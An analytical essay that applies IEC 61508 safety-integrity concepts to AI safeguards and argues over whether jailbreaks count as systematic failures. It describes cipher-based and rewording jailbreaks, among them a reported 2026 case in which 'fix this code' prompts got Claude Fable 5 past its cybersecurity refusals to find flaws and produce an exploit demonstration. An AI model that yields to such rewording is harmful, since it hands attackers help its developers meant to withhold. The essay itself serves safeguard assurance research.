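# Jailbreaks as Systematic Failures: What IEC 61508 Implies for Measuring and Assuring AI Safeguards

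## Background: safety functions, integrity levels and AI safeguards

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for the functional safety of electrical, electronic and programmable electronic systems, meaning safety equipment that runs on wiring, circuits or software. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a worldwide body made up of national committees, published the first edition in 1998. Introductory slides from the IEC (2022) list typical uses, including emergency shutdown systems, gas burner controls, railway signalling and the interlocks that stop a machine when someone opens its guard. Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on such equipment responding correctly to its inputs. It includes a switch that cuts a boiler's burner when the pressure climbs, but not a thick wall around the boiler, which protects people without responding to anything.

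Companies that build large language models, the AI systems that write text in answer to requests, also depend on safeguards that must respond correctly to their inputs. They train the models to decline requests for harmful help and run filters alongside them, but some users find inputs, called jailbreaks, that get past both. Developers and testers usually report jailbreaks as percentages, which resemble the failure probabilities used in safety engineering. Whether the two are the same kind of number depends on definitions from both fields, and the engineering definitions are older and stricter.

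### The standard

The edition in force is the second, from 2010. It has seven parts:

1. general requirements
2. requirements for the safety-related systems themselves, chiefly their hardware
3. software requirements
4. definitions and abbreviations
5. example methods for determining safety integrity levels
6. guidelines for applying Parts 2 and 3
7. an overview of techniques and measures

*Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC, 2010, Part 1) is meant to let other committees derive standards for their own sectors, and to let engineers use it directly in sectors without one. The process industries, machinery and nuclear power all have standards derived from it. Hazard analysts must consider malevolent and unauthorised actions, but the standard does not cover the precautions that keep unauthorised people from defeating a safety system,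 and refers readers to security standards for those.

Voting on Part 1 of the third edition of IEC 61508 closes on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026). *Standards Development*, a page from The 61508 Association, an industry group whose members help to revise the standard, puts publication in early 2027.

### From a hazard to a safety integrity level

The standard organises safety work as a lifecycle of 16 steps, from first concept to decommissioning. Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, illustrates them with a car. Safety work proper begins at the third step, hazard and risk analysis, where engineers ask how the system could become dangerous. A wheel that comes off at speed counts as a danger, but an engine that cuts out on starting is only a nuisance. At the fourth step, engineers turn each danger into a requirement (the wheels must not come loose), and at the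 fifth they assign each requirement to the relevant parts of the system. Some dangers need no safety function. According to a basic guide to the standard, *Functional safety and IEC 61508* (2004), functional safety is only one way of dealing with a hazard, and removing the hazard through design is of primary importance.

A safety function is a function that a system must perform to bring a hazard to a safe condition or keep it there. When a hazard calls for one, engineers use the hazard analysis to specify what the function must do (its functionality) and the risk assessment to specify how dependably it must do it (its integrity). In an example from the IEC slides, a valve prevents a pressure vessel from rupturing. The functionality is that the valve should open within two seconds when the pressure in the vessel rises to 2.6 bar, and the integrity is that the function should meet safety integrity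 level 2 with a risk reduction of 150.

A safety integrity level (SIL) is one of four grades of dependability, from SIL 1 (lowest) to SIL 4 (highest). Each grade corresponds to a range of values on each of two measures, and which measure applies depends on how often the safety function has to act. Some functions may go years without a demand, which is an occasion on which they have to act. They are graded by their average probability of failure on demand (PFD), the probability that the function fails dangerously when a demand occurs. Other functions, such as railway signalling, act often or all the time and are graded by their average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. The dividing line is one demand a year. Rausand's *Reliability of Safety Systems* sets the two scales side by side, and the IEC slides add the equivalent risk reduction for functions that act on demand.

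| SIL | Low demand: average PFD | Risk reduction at that PFD | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | over 10,000, up to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | over 1,000, up to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | over 100, up to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | over 10, up to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

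Lundteigen and Rausand's *Concepts and Requirements* puts the SIL 2 row in everyday terms, saying that a function that acts on demand must fail less than once in 100 demands, and one that acts continuously must fail less than once in 100 years (rounding a year to 10,000 hours). The valve on the pressure vessel belongs in the first column. A risk reduction of 150 means a PFD of 1/150, or about 0.0067, which is within the SIL 2 band. If the pressure reached a dangerous level once in ten years, an unprotected vessel would rupture about that often, and a vessel with the valve about once in 1,500 years. The function makes the harm less frequent but does not change its severity.

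Engineers average the chance of failure over the interval between tests because hardware faults can go undetected. A seized valve looks normal until someone tests it or the pressure rises, so the chance of failure grows until the next test.

IEC allows no failure target below 10⁻⁵ per demand or 10⁻⁹ per hour for a single system, because it judges that relatively complex systems cannot currently do better. SIL 1 is the lowest level, so a function that fails on one demand in five has no SIL. Lundteigen and Rausand give SIL 1 or 2 as typical for ordinary process shutdowns, SIL 3 for the last line of protection against overpressure in a pipeline, and SIL 4 for critical functions in railway signalling.

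A SIL applies to a whole safety function, which might consist of a sensor that reads the pressure, a controller that processes the reading, and a valve that moves in response. A manufacturer can sell a valve suitable for use in a SIL 2 function, but the valve on its own has no SIL. Lundteigen and Rausand distinguish three SILs that can differ for the same safety function: the SIL that the risk analysis requires, the SIL that designers claim before installation based on analysis and tests, and the SIL that operating experience supports.

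The required level depends on a judgement about how much risk is tolerable, and the standard is less firm about this than its table suggests. It defines tolerable risk as risk that is acceptable in a given context, "based on the current values of society". Ladkin objects that this does not specify who does the accepting. When he wrote, more than 5,000 people a year died on German roads and Germans kept driving, so German roads were safe by the letter of the definition. His complaint is fair. It does not make the method useless, but it does mean that someone has to choose the target on grounds outside engineering before a SIL is meaningful.

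IEC 61508 divides dangerous failures into random hardware failures and systematic failures. Random hardware failures result from physical degradation and occur at unpredictable times. Systematic failures have a cause such as a wrong specification or a software error, and they recur until someone changes the design or procedure behind them. Engineers calculate failure rates only for random hardware failures and rely on rigorous development to address systematic ones. The standard grades the resulting confidence in a component as its systematic capability, from SC 1 to SC 4. These grades correspond to the four SILs but are not failure rates.

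### Safeguards on AI models

A safeguard, in what follows, is any measure that stops a model from giving harmful help. Two kinds matter most.

In refusal training, a developer takes a model that has already learned to produce text and trains it further on harmful requests, rewarding refusals and discouraging answers that help. This changes the model itself, adjusting the same numerical parameters that produce everything else it writes. The model learns a tendency to refuse, which the developer hopes will extend to requests that were not in the training data. The code contains no list of forbidden topics, and engineers cannot determine the rule the model follows by reading its parameters.

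A safety classifier is a separate model that screens the main model's inputs, outputs, or both. It scores how likely each text is to be harmful, and the system blocks any text that scores above a threshold the developer chooses. A lower threshold blocks more harmful exchanges but also more innocent ones, such as a chemistry student's homework.

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that produces behaviour the developer built the safeguards to prevent. The definition depends only on the result, so a plain question that happens to get a harmful answer counts. Most jailbreaks work on one request or a few. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as most questions about making biological weapons, so someone who has one does not need to start again with each new question.

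The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts in a test that the testers or an automated judge count as successful. The result depends on what the testers divide by. If they make ten attempts at each of 40 harmful requests and 20 attempts succeed, each on a different request, the rate is 5% by attempt (20 of 400) and 50% by request (20 of 40).

### The safeguard as a safety function

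The terms of IEC 61508 correspond fairly well to those used for AI safeguards. The safeguard is the safety function, a harmful request is the demand, and the dangerous failure is harmful compliance, in which the model gives help it should have withheld.

| | Pressure vessel | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | The pressure rises to 2.6 bar | A harmful request arrives |
| Safety function | Sensor, controller and valve release the pressure | Refusal training and classifiers withhold the harmful answer |
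| Dangerous failure | The valve stays shut | The model gives the harmful help |
| Spurious action | The valve opens at normal pressure | The model refuses a harmless request |

The last row matters because, in Rausand's account, a safety system has two main duties, to act when a demand occurs and not to act when there is none. AI developers trade one against the other whenever they move a classifier's threshold. A dangerous failure in this sense does not necessarily lead to injury, since someone still has to act on the harmful answer and may fail. Likewise, the valve's record includes every time it stayed shut, whether or not anyone was nearby.

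This is all an analogy and does not assume that any AI safeguard holds a SIL. The 2010 text does not explain how a language model could earn one, though the third edition may say a little more. The committee draft circulated in February 2025, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), divides AI software into three classes according to how well existing safety methods can handle it. The draft applies the standard to class I, and to class II with extra requirements from a companion specification. For class III, it mentions that the SIL concept can apply only to the hardware that runs the software. Refusal training seems unlikely to fall in class I. The draft is marked as subject to change.

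The analogy is also imperfect because it is unclear which column of the SIL table applies. An ASR looks like a PFD, since both divide failures by occasions. But a popular AI service receives harmful requests far more often than once a year, so its safeguards would fall under the standard's hourly measure. Suppose that 100 harmful requests arrive every hour and that the safeguards fail on one in 10,000. That failure rate would be in the SIL 3 band on the per-demand scale. But it amounts to one dangerous failure every 100 hours, or roughly one every four days, which is a thousand times too frequent even for SIL 1 on the hourly scale.

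For the gravest harms, counting demands across the whole service seems better than counting them per account. Each user account could instead be treated as a separate plant with its own valve, and most accounts would never see a demand. That method suits pressure vessels because a rupture hurts the people near that vessel, but the harm from help with a weapon is not confined to the account that obtained it. Under either method, the remaining risk depends on the number of attempts as well as the per-attempt percentage, and the required SIL also depends on a decision about what frequency of harm society would tolerate.

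Another difficulty is that the risk reductions from two protective layers multiply only if the layers do not fail for the same reason. Rausand treats a layer as independent only if engineers can show that it has no potential for common cause failures with the others. If a developer bases both refusal training and a classifier on similar models and similar examples of harmful requests, one unusual input might get past both. Multiplying their separate failure rates would then make the pair look much safer than it is.

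Deciding whether to use a number at all is harder than choosing one and combining it with others. The valve's PFD is based on how metal and electronics wear out, but a model's parameters do not wear out. If jailbreaks are systematic failures, can a percentage describe them, or can only an account of how the developer built the safeguard do so?

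## Why the standard gives rates for hardware faults and none for design faults

IEC 61508 leaves design faults out of its failure calculations. Ladkin (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, said the committee did this deliberately and called the subject controversial. He was replying to a remark that the standard ignores the probability that a hardware design is incorrect, and he agreed, adding that it does the same for software. The standard therefore separates equipment that breaks from equipment, hardware or software, that was wrong from the start. This distinction depends on two definitions in Part 4.

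### The two definitions

Definition 3.6.5 covers random hardware failures, which come from physical degradation. In *Systematic and random error in systems*, Ladkin (2018) reproduces the definitions with their notes and warns that "random" here means "your kit breaks" and does not have its statistical meaning.

Definition 3.6.6 defines a systematic failure as one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause". Only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures, documentation or something similar can remove that cause. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014), an entry in the IEC's online vocabulary, has the same wording. "Deterministic" describes the link between cause and failure, and the timing can still be unpredictable. If a controller's software mishandles one combination of sensor readings, it will fail whenever that combination arises, but people may not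 know when that will be.

According to the notes to 3.6.6, repair without modification usually leaves the cause of a systematic failure in place, and engineers can bring on the failure by simulating its cause. The listed examples of causes are all human errors in the safety requirements, in the design, manufacture, installation or operation of hardware, or in the writing of software. Under the last note, every failure of a safety-related system is either a random hardware failure or a systematic failure. Software does not corrode or crack, so all software failures are systematic.

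If the valve on the pressure vessel seizes through corrosion, that is a random hardware failure, and replacing the valve fixes it. If the designer chose a valve too small for the vessel, the failure is systematic even though it occurs in hardware, and a new valve of the same size would not fix it.

Some failures are hard to classify as random or systematic. In a 2018 reply to Ladkin, also titled *Systematic and random error in systems*, Morgan called the first definition incomplete and gave the example of stray photons that corrupt a bit in memory. In the journal article *Systematic Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure* (September 2025), Schäbe describes a mechanical part that breaks from fatigue because it was designed too thin. Fatigue is a form of degradation, but here a design error caused it. Schäbe counts the failure as systematic, which seems right because a replacement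 of the same thickness would fail in the same way.

The notes to 3.6.5 explain why engineers calculate rates for random hardware failures but not for systematic failures. Components degrade through many mechanisms and at different speeds, so equipment with many components fails at unpredictable times but at rates that engineers can predict with reasonable accuracy. According to Note 2, systematic failures "cannot be accurately predicted" because the events that lead to them are hard to foresee.

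The note's claim is about accuracy, but safety engineers often repeat it in a stronger form. For example, the training slides *Systematic Capability for Elements* (Reeve, 2014) state that systematic failures cannot be quantified. The note's wording could mean either that systematic failures have a probability nobody can estimate well or that they have no probability at all.

### How engineers obtain a hardware failure rate

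In principle, a hardware failure rate is the number of failures counted divided by the hours of operation. If 1,000 identical sensors run for a year, they accumulate 8.76 million hours. If 18 fail, the rate is about 2.1 failures per million hours.

Few analysts do this counting themselves. According to Schäbe, they take rates from handbooks and published tables, or from their own life tests and operating records. They usually assume that the rate is constant, which is true for only part of a component's life. Failures are frequent at first, as badly made units fail, then settle to a steady rate, and rise again as parts wear out. To stay in the steady period, manufacturers can run new units for a while before delivery (a burn-in), and owners can replace old ones before they wear out. Schäbe found that safety standards cover both precautions inconsistently. Analysts also have to adapt rates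 measured under other conditions to those of a new plant, and he observes that they often do so by simple engineering judgement, so hardware rates are less precise than their decimal places suggest.

Still, they support a real calculation. Reeve gives an example data sheet for a position sensor. The sensor's self-diagnostics, which run in under a second, catch 60% of its dangerous failures. The rest stay hidden until a proof test, a periodic check for failures the diagnostics miss. These hidden failures occur at a rate λ of 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Suppose the owner tests the sensor once a year, so the test interval T is 8,760 hours.

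1. At a time t after the last test, the probability that the sensor has failed is 1 − e^(−λt). While λt is small, this is very nearly λt.
2. The probability therefore climbs in a straight line from zero, just after a test, to λT, or about 0.018, just before the next one. The test reveals any failure, the owner repairs it, and the line starts again from zero.
3. The average height of that line is half its maximum, so PFDavg ≈ λT/2 = (2.1 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760)/2 ≈ 0.0092.

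The data sheet lists 0.0094. It leaves the test interval to the safety manual, but a yearly test would account for the figure, allowing for rounding.

The result is a share of time, because the standard defines PFDavg as the average unavailability of the safety function (*IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*). On average, this sensor is out of action for about 80 hours a year without anyone knowing. Testing every six months would halve PFDavg to 0.0046, and testing every two years would double it to 0.018, which is outside the SIL 2 band.

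Engineers add the sensor's PFD to those of the controller and the valve, and SIL 2 requires a total below 0.01. This sensor's PFD of 0.0094 would leave less than 0.0006 for the controller and the valve combined.

### Where the calculation breaks down for design faults

The counting relied on 1,000 sensors failing separately, but a design fault is the same in every copy. If all 1,000 sensors contain the same software error, each will fail when it meets the condition that triggers the error, and only then. Together they test one design under the conditions of 1,000 owners. If those conditions are all alike, the other 999 sensors add very little information to the first.

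The formula also applies only to equipment that gets worse with time. Software does not wear out, as Redmill (2000) points out in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, so an error in it is as dangerous in the first hour as in the ten-thousandth. A proof test helps with hardware because it finds units that have failed since the last test. With a design fault, the test either includes the triggering condition and would have exposed the fault on the first day, or omits it and the equipment passes every time. Shortening T, the interval between tests, therefore does not make a failure from a design fault less likely.

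Operating records are also a problem, because engineers normally change software after it causes a dangerous failure, and *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation* treats the changed software as a new item. The failure record then describes a version that is no longer used. *Random versus Systematic Failures*, by the safety-equipment certifier exida, attributes the committee's decision to this kind of repair. The members thought a change could permanently fix a systematic failure, and a removed fault has no future failure rate.

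That reasoning is weaker than it looks, because it applies to faults that engineers have found, and the danger to a plant comes from the ones they have not found. The points above rule out the formula λT/2, but not statistics about how often a triggering condition arises, which is the idea behind statistical testing of software.

Design faults can also invalidate the hardware failure rate. A failure rate measured in one place holds in another only if no new influence overwhelms the equipment and the loads on it stay similar. Schäbe gives this as the reason safety standards require more than probability, which reliability textbooks treat as sufficient. His example is railway electronics with no isolation from the high voltage that drives the trains. If that voltage reaches the electronics, they fail at once, however good their laboratory record. Under a heavier mechanical load, the equipment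 still has a failure rate, but it differs from the measured one.

Schäbe reports that standards committees introduced measures against systematic failures so that engineers could treat those failures as negligible compared with random ones. If the measures work, the hardware failure rate covers nearly all of the risk, but otherwise it may cover only a minor part.

### What replaces the number

A design gets a systematic capability grade, from SC 1 to SC 4, instead of a rate. Under the definition in Part 4, a grade covers one specified function of an element (a component such as a sensor) and holds only if the user follows the safety manual. In an example from Reeve, a temperature transmitter has SC 2 for measuring 0 to 100 °C to within 2 °C. Someone who uses it at 300 °C cannot rely on the grade.

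Systematic capability (SC) limits the SIL of the functions an element can implement. As Ladkin explains, engineers can use an object with SC 3 to implement a SIL 3 function, but not an object with SC 2. A lower failure rate does not compensate for a lower SC, although a separate rule allows some credit for combining independent elements. Reeve's data sheet for the position sensor lists four failure rates and a PFDavg for the hardware, but only a grade, SC 2, for the design.

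A manufacturer can justify the grade by one of three routes.

- **Route 1S, compliant development.** The manufacturer develops the element according to the standard's lifecycle, uses the techniques prescribed for the intended SIL, and keeps documents to prove it.
- **Route 2S, proven in use.** The manufacturer argues from the element's performance in earlier service. This works only if the old use resembles the new one and if someone would have noticed and recorded the failures. A software fault that disappears on restart may never get into the records.
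- **Route 3S, assessment of existing software.** This is for software that someone wrote without following the standard. The developer has to show after the fact that it meets requirements set out in Part 3.

Route 1S relies on tables of techniques. Those for software are in Annexes A and B of Part 3, and Part 2 has similar tables for the system as a whole. Each table covers one stage of the work and shows how strongly the standard recommends each technique at each SIL. The rows below come from Reeve's reproduction of a Part 2 table on validation, the final check that a finished system meets its safety requirements.

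| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project management | M, low | M, low | M, medium | M, high |
| Functional testing | HR, high | HR, high | HR, high | HR, high |
| Black-box testing | R, low | R, low | R, medium | R, high |
| Statistical testing | – | – | R, medium | R, high |
| Field experience | R, low | R, low | R, medium | NR |

M means mandatory, HR highly recommended, R recommended and NR not recommended, and a dash means no recommendation. The second word in a cell is the effectiveness required of the technique, which the standard describes in prose. For project management, low effectiveness includes defined responsibilities, a schedule and trained staff, while high effectiveness includes validation by people independent of the designers. An assessor can check all of this from documents and interviews, though Reeve acknowledges that assessing systematic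 capability takes some qualitative judgement.

The requirements in the tables get stricter as the SIL rises, but the tables give no failure rates or estimates of how many faults a technique removes. Redmill describes the choice of processes for each SIL as value judgements about what would support a reasonable claim to have met that SIL. Schäbe similarly writes that groups of experts compiled the measures from experience, sometimes borrowing from standards in other fields.

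### A target for the whole function and a calculation for part of it

In *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, Fowler (2022) quotes Part 4's definition of safety integrity as the probability that a safety-related system will perform its safety functions satisfactorily under all the stated conditions. This definition does not exempt failures caused by bad design, and a software error can rupture a vessel just as a hardware fault can. But when engineers show that they have met a SIL's numerical target, they calculate only the probability of hardware failures.

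Suppose the hardware protecting the pressure vessel has a calculated PFD of 0.0067, which is within SIL 2, but the controller's software misreads very fast rises in pressure, and one dangerous rise in 50 is that fast. The function will fail on about 2.7% of demands, which is SIL 1 performance, though the hardware's calculated PFD will still be 0.0067. If the developers used every technique in the SIL 2 tables but missed the error, the controller will still have SC 2.

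Leaving out a rate for design faults is defensible. When engineers built safety systems from simple components, they could estimate a system's reliability by adding up the components' failure rates. That method does not work for software, and a standard that required a complete calculation would have forced people to make up the software part. According to Redmill, the standards kept numerical targets because better testing might one day make them measurable, and because a number means the same thing in different industries. He writes that the targets for continuously operating systems are so strict that no software-based system can be shown to have met them, and that their purpose is to set how rigorous development must be.

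Two other documents from the 1990s, both discussed by Redmill, avoided the mismatch because they don't imply that a software developer has demonstrated one failure in 10,000 demands. The British motor industry's software guidelines of 1994 described acceptable failure rates in words, from "reasonably possible" to "extremely improbable", because nobody could measure low software failure rates with confidence. The UK defence standard 00-56 defined a SIL as an indicator of the protection required against systematic failure.

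Critics object mainly to inferring reliability from rigour. Ladkin (2011), in *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems*, writes that there is "no reliably-demonstrated causal connection between process methods and product quality". Quality also depends on how well people did the work, which the tables capture poorly. His example is the entry "formal methods", a family of hundreds of mathematical techniques for specifying and checking software, which the standard highly recommends for the most critical uses. Suppose a summer intern at a company uses a theorem prover to prove that the design meets the requirements. The company could tick the box even if she had misunderstood the requirements or it had shipped a different design from the one she checked. Ladkin would replace the single entry with 26 specific tasks and also require evidence about the software itself.

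Redmill cites a related warning from two other engineers, Hamilton and Rees, that a system is not shown to be SIL 3 just because the customer required SIL 3 and the developers followed the SIL 3 process. The developers can claim that they followed good practice and produced the evidence appropriate to SIL 3, which increases confidence but usually falls short of proof. Schäbe favours using the measures but agrees that nobody can strictly prove them sufficient for any given SIL. He adds that it seems impossible to quantify how far systematic failures might shift the calculated probability.

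The critics all see some value in rigour. Ladkin calls the general idea "sort of right", though he dislikes the "check-boxy" way the standard awards the grade. He would trust software written in SPARK, a programming language designed for mathematical checking, and translated by verified tools, over code from an unsupervised contractor. His comparison is hard to dispute, but it only ranks the two products. It does not show whether the better one fails ten times or a thousand times less often, and the SIL bands are a factor of ten apart. Reading SC 3 as a failure probability below one in 1,000 therefore assumes a link between rigour and failure probability that nobody has measured.

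Some engineers would rather include systematic failures in the calculation than leave them out. *PDS Method Handbook* (Hauge and Onshus, 2009) gives a method for calculating the unavailability of safety systems that covers software and human failures as well as technical ones. Its scope matches the SIL target better than that of a hardware-only calculation. But the analyst cannot estimate the software share from component wear, so the total is only as reliable as the evidence or judgement used instead.

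## Does a jailbreak fit the definition of a systematic failure?

To count as a systematic failure, a jailbreak must have a deterministic cause that testers can reproduce, that every copy of the system shares, and that only a change such as a redesign can remove. It must also make the system do something its specification rules out, since otherwise the system hasn't failed. Some jailbreaks easily meet all of these conditions. In June 2026, however, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about whether one jailbreak of the model Claude Fable 5 was a failure.

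### An easy case

Suppose a developer's policy forbids its model from giving instructions for making a nerve agent. The model refuses a plain request but complies every time someone writes the request in an obscure cipher.

The specification is clear here. The *Functional Safety Podcast* from Kenexis, a process-safety consultancy, covers the notes to the standard's definition of "failure". One note allows engineers to specify a function as behaviour to avoid, and any occurrence of that behaviour is then a failure. Refusal is a function of this kind. Another note describes a latent fault, which leads to a failure only in particular circumstances. The model has had such a fault since training, and the cipher creates the circumstances in which it leads to a failure.

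A jailbreak is also linked deterministically to a cause, although nobody can point to a faulty line of code. Engineers know the trigger and can guess at the cause, perhaps a lack of enciphered requests in the training data. The definition only requires that a cause exists, even if nobody has found it. However, engineers who have not found the cause cannot easily show that they have removed it.

One message reproduces the failure. Restarting the server or moving the model to new hardware does not remove the fault, but retraining the model or the classifier on enciphered requests might. The condition is fairly easy to meet because the definition also allows for changes to operating procedures, so closing the accounts of people who send enciphered requests might count too.

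A popular service runs many copies of the same model, and the cipher works on all of them, so an identical backup adds no protection. Here, a "copy" includes the safeguards as well as the model. If two companies build on the same model but use different classifiers, the cipher might get past only one of the classifiers.

### When the same prompt works only sometimes

Many jailbreaks are less reliable than the cipher. A language model writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every candidate, and the system usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next.

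The draw changes from try to try, but the probabilities behind it stay the same. If the model, the prompt and the settings are fixed, there is a fixed probability p that the answer will be harmful. Take a prompt with p = 0.2:

- One try produces a harmful answer with probability 0.2, and nobody can tell in advance whether it will.
- Ten independent tries produce at least one harmful answer with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89.
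- On average, the first harmful answer takes 1/p = 5 tries.

A prompt that works one time in five fits badly with a strict reading of "deterministic". IADC's *Random Failure*, an entry in the drilling contractors' lexicon, reproduces a note from ISO/TR 12489, a technical report on reliability modelling. According to the note, systematic failures occur with a probability of 1 when some conditions are met, so this prompt does not qualify.

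One reply is to treat the random draw as one of the conditions. The random numbers typically come from software that repeats the same sequence whenever it starts from the same value, called a seed. With the same prompt, seed and arithmetic, the harmful answer appears every time. Engineers class failures from ordinary software faults as systematic even though operators often cannot predict when they will occur. This reply satisfies the letter of the definition, but it is less useful to outside testers, who often cannot set the seed of a model that runs on someone else's servers.

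The other reply sets the requirement on p itself. Suppose the developer requires the probability of a harmful answer to this prompt to be below 1 in 10,000. Every copy of a model with p = 0.2 violates that requirement all the time, even when a particular answer is harmless. The violation is therefore systematic, and each harmful answer is one draw from a faulty design. This view seems better for sampled outputs because testers can estimate p by repeating the prompt. But the developer has to say what value of p is tolerable. A model that samples its answers usually has some tiny probability of giving a harmful one, so requiring p to be exactly zero would make almost every harmful request evidence of a design fault.

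Calling the event a random hardware failure would not help. No part has degraded, and a new server would give the same p.

IEC 61511, the process industries' version of the standard, defines systematic failure more loosely. *IEC 61511 is Wrong About Systematic Failures* criticizes the standard for including many non-deterministic failures and for advising engineers to leave those out of SIL calculations too. A sampled jailbreak would fit this looser definition without any argument about seeds, but engineers could then no longer cite determinism as the reason for refusing to give it a failure rate.

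### Claude Fable 5: the order and the report

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. Both run on the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards would block cybersecurity tasks or pass them to a less powerful model, Claude Opus 4.8.

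Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told US officials that its researchers had jailbroken Fable 5. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. According to an Anthropic source quoted there, the government phoned the company at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw both models, citing a "national security threat" without further details.

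The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It used export controls to bar every foreign national from both models, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government had used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

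The two sides disagree about what happened in between. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Sacks also said the jailbreak got past the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos (Tom's Hardware, *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*). In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. It said that the government had given it only verbal evidence and that other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass.

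The fullest public description of Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's request. She says in an Atlantic article, quoted by Willison (2026), that Anthropic is not paying her. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers collected open-source code with publicly catalogued vulnerabilities and wrote some new code with deliberate flaws. Fable 5 refused when they asked it to "review the code for security issues", but complied when they then asked it to "fix this code". They took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that tested the repairs.

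Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), says that the model identified a number of vulnerabilities and produced code showing how to exploit one of them. The statement of 12 June mentioned only the vulnerabilities.

### Rewording and partial answers

The earlier refusal does not make the failure less systematic. A fault can depend on wording just as it can depend on a combination of sensor readings, and anyone who knows the second wording can try it. It is harder to decide whether both wordings make the same demand on the safeguards. If the demand is an attempt to find flaws in some code, the safeguards blocked one phrasing and missed another. But if the literal request defines the demand, "fix this code" asks for a repair, and the safeguards had nothing to block. Moussouris takes the second view, arguing that the prompts worked because they were defensive requests.

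The pressure in a vessel either reaches 2.6 bar or does not, so it is clear whether a demand on the safety function has occurred. For a language model, the specification has to define whether a request counts as harmful because of its wording, its apparent purpose or what the answer would make possible. Without that definition, testers who read the same exchange can disagree about whether a demand occurred.

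Partial answers raise a similar problem. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* quotes Moussouris as saying that a multistage process could turn the test scripts into proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates an attack. So Fable 5 did some of the work and people did the rest. In the IEC's example, a valve must open within two seconds, and one that takes three has failed even though it opened. A safeguard needs a similar limit on how much of an attack an answer may contain. It also needs a rule on whether that limit applies to each answer or to all the answers in a session, because several permitted answers could add up to a prohibited one.

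### Was the output prohibited?

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers are supposed to do. It sorts requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended handling |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, removal of stolen data | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Exploit development, penetration testing, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
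| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing simple or already identified flaws | Allow |

The behaviour in Amazon's report fits more than one row. Repairing known flaws is benign use, and finding flaws that other models can find is low-risk. Code that exploits a flaw looks like high-risk use, and Anthropic says elsewhere in the same document that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. But testing a repair often requires attempting the attack it should stop, so a defender's test script can also serve as an attacker's demonstration.

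Anthropic argues that the output gave attackers nothing new. In its own tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* describes an open letter in which dozens of security professionals agreed with Anthropic and questioned whether the reported behaviour even qualified as an offensive capability. The letter is weak evidence about the report itself, since Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had not yet read the report. However, Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, a newsletter from a US non-profit, says that the safeguards were supposed to block this type of use.

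Both positions can be right because Anthropic set its classifiers to block more than it considered dangerous. Anthropic calls these extra requests, which are probably harmless, a safety margin, and it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A jailbreak that reaches only into the margin obtains something the classifiers might have blocked, but not the harmful behaviour they exist to prevent. Anthropic says every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June was of this kind.

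Pressure valves have margins too. A designer might set a valve to open at 2.6 bar on a vessel that would burst at 4 bar. If the valve opens at 3 bar, it has failed to meet its specification, though nobody is hurt. Anthropic's margin is less exact. The company expects many low-risk requests to get through and gives no rule for which ones, so a single request that gets through in the margin may not violate the specification.

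On this evidence, finding the vulnerabilities was probably not a dangerous failure. The exploit demonstration is harder to excuse, because even if other models could write the exploit, that would make the harm small without showing that the specification allowed it. Under the published list, the demonstration looks like a failure with minor consequences. But Anthropic published that list only after the event, so an assessor would want to see the version in force on 9 June.

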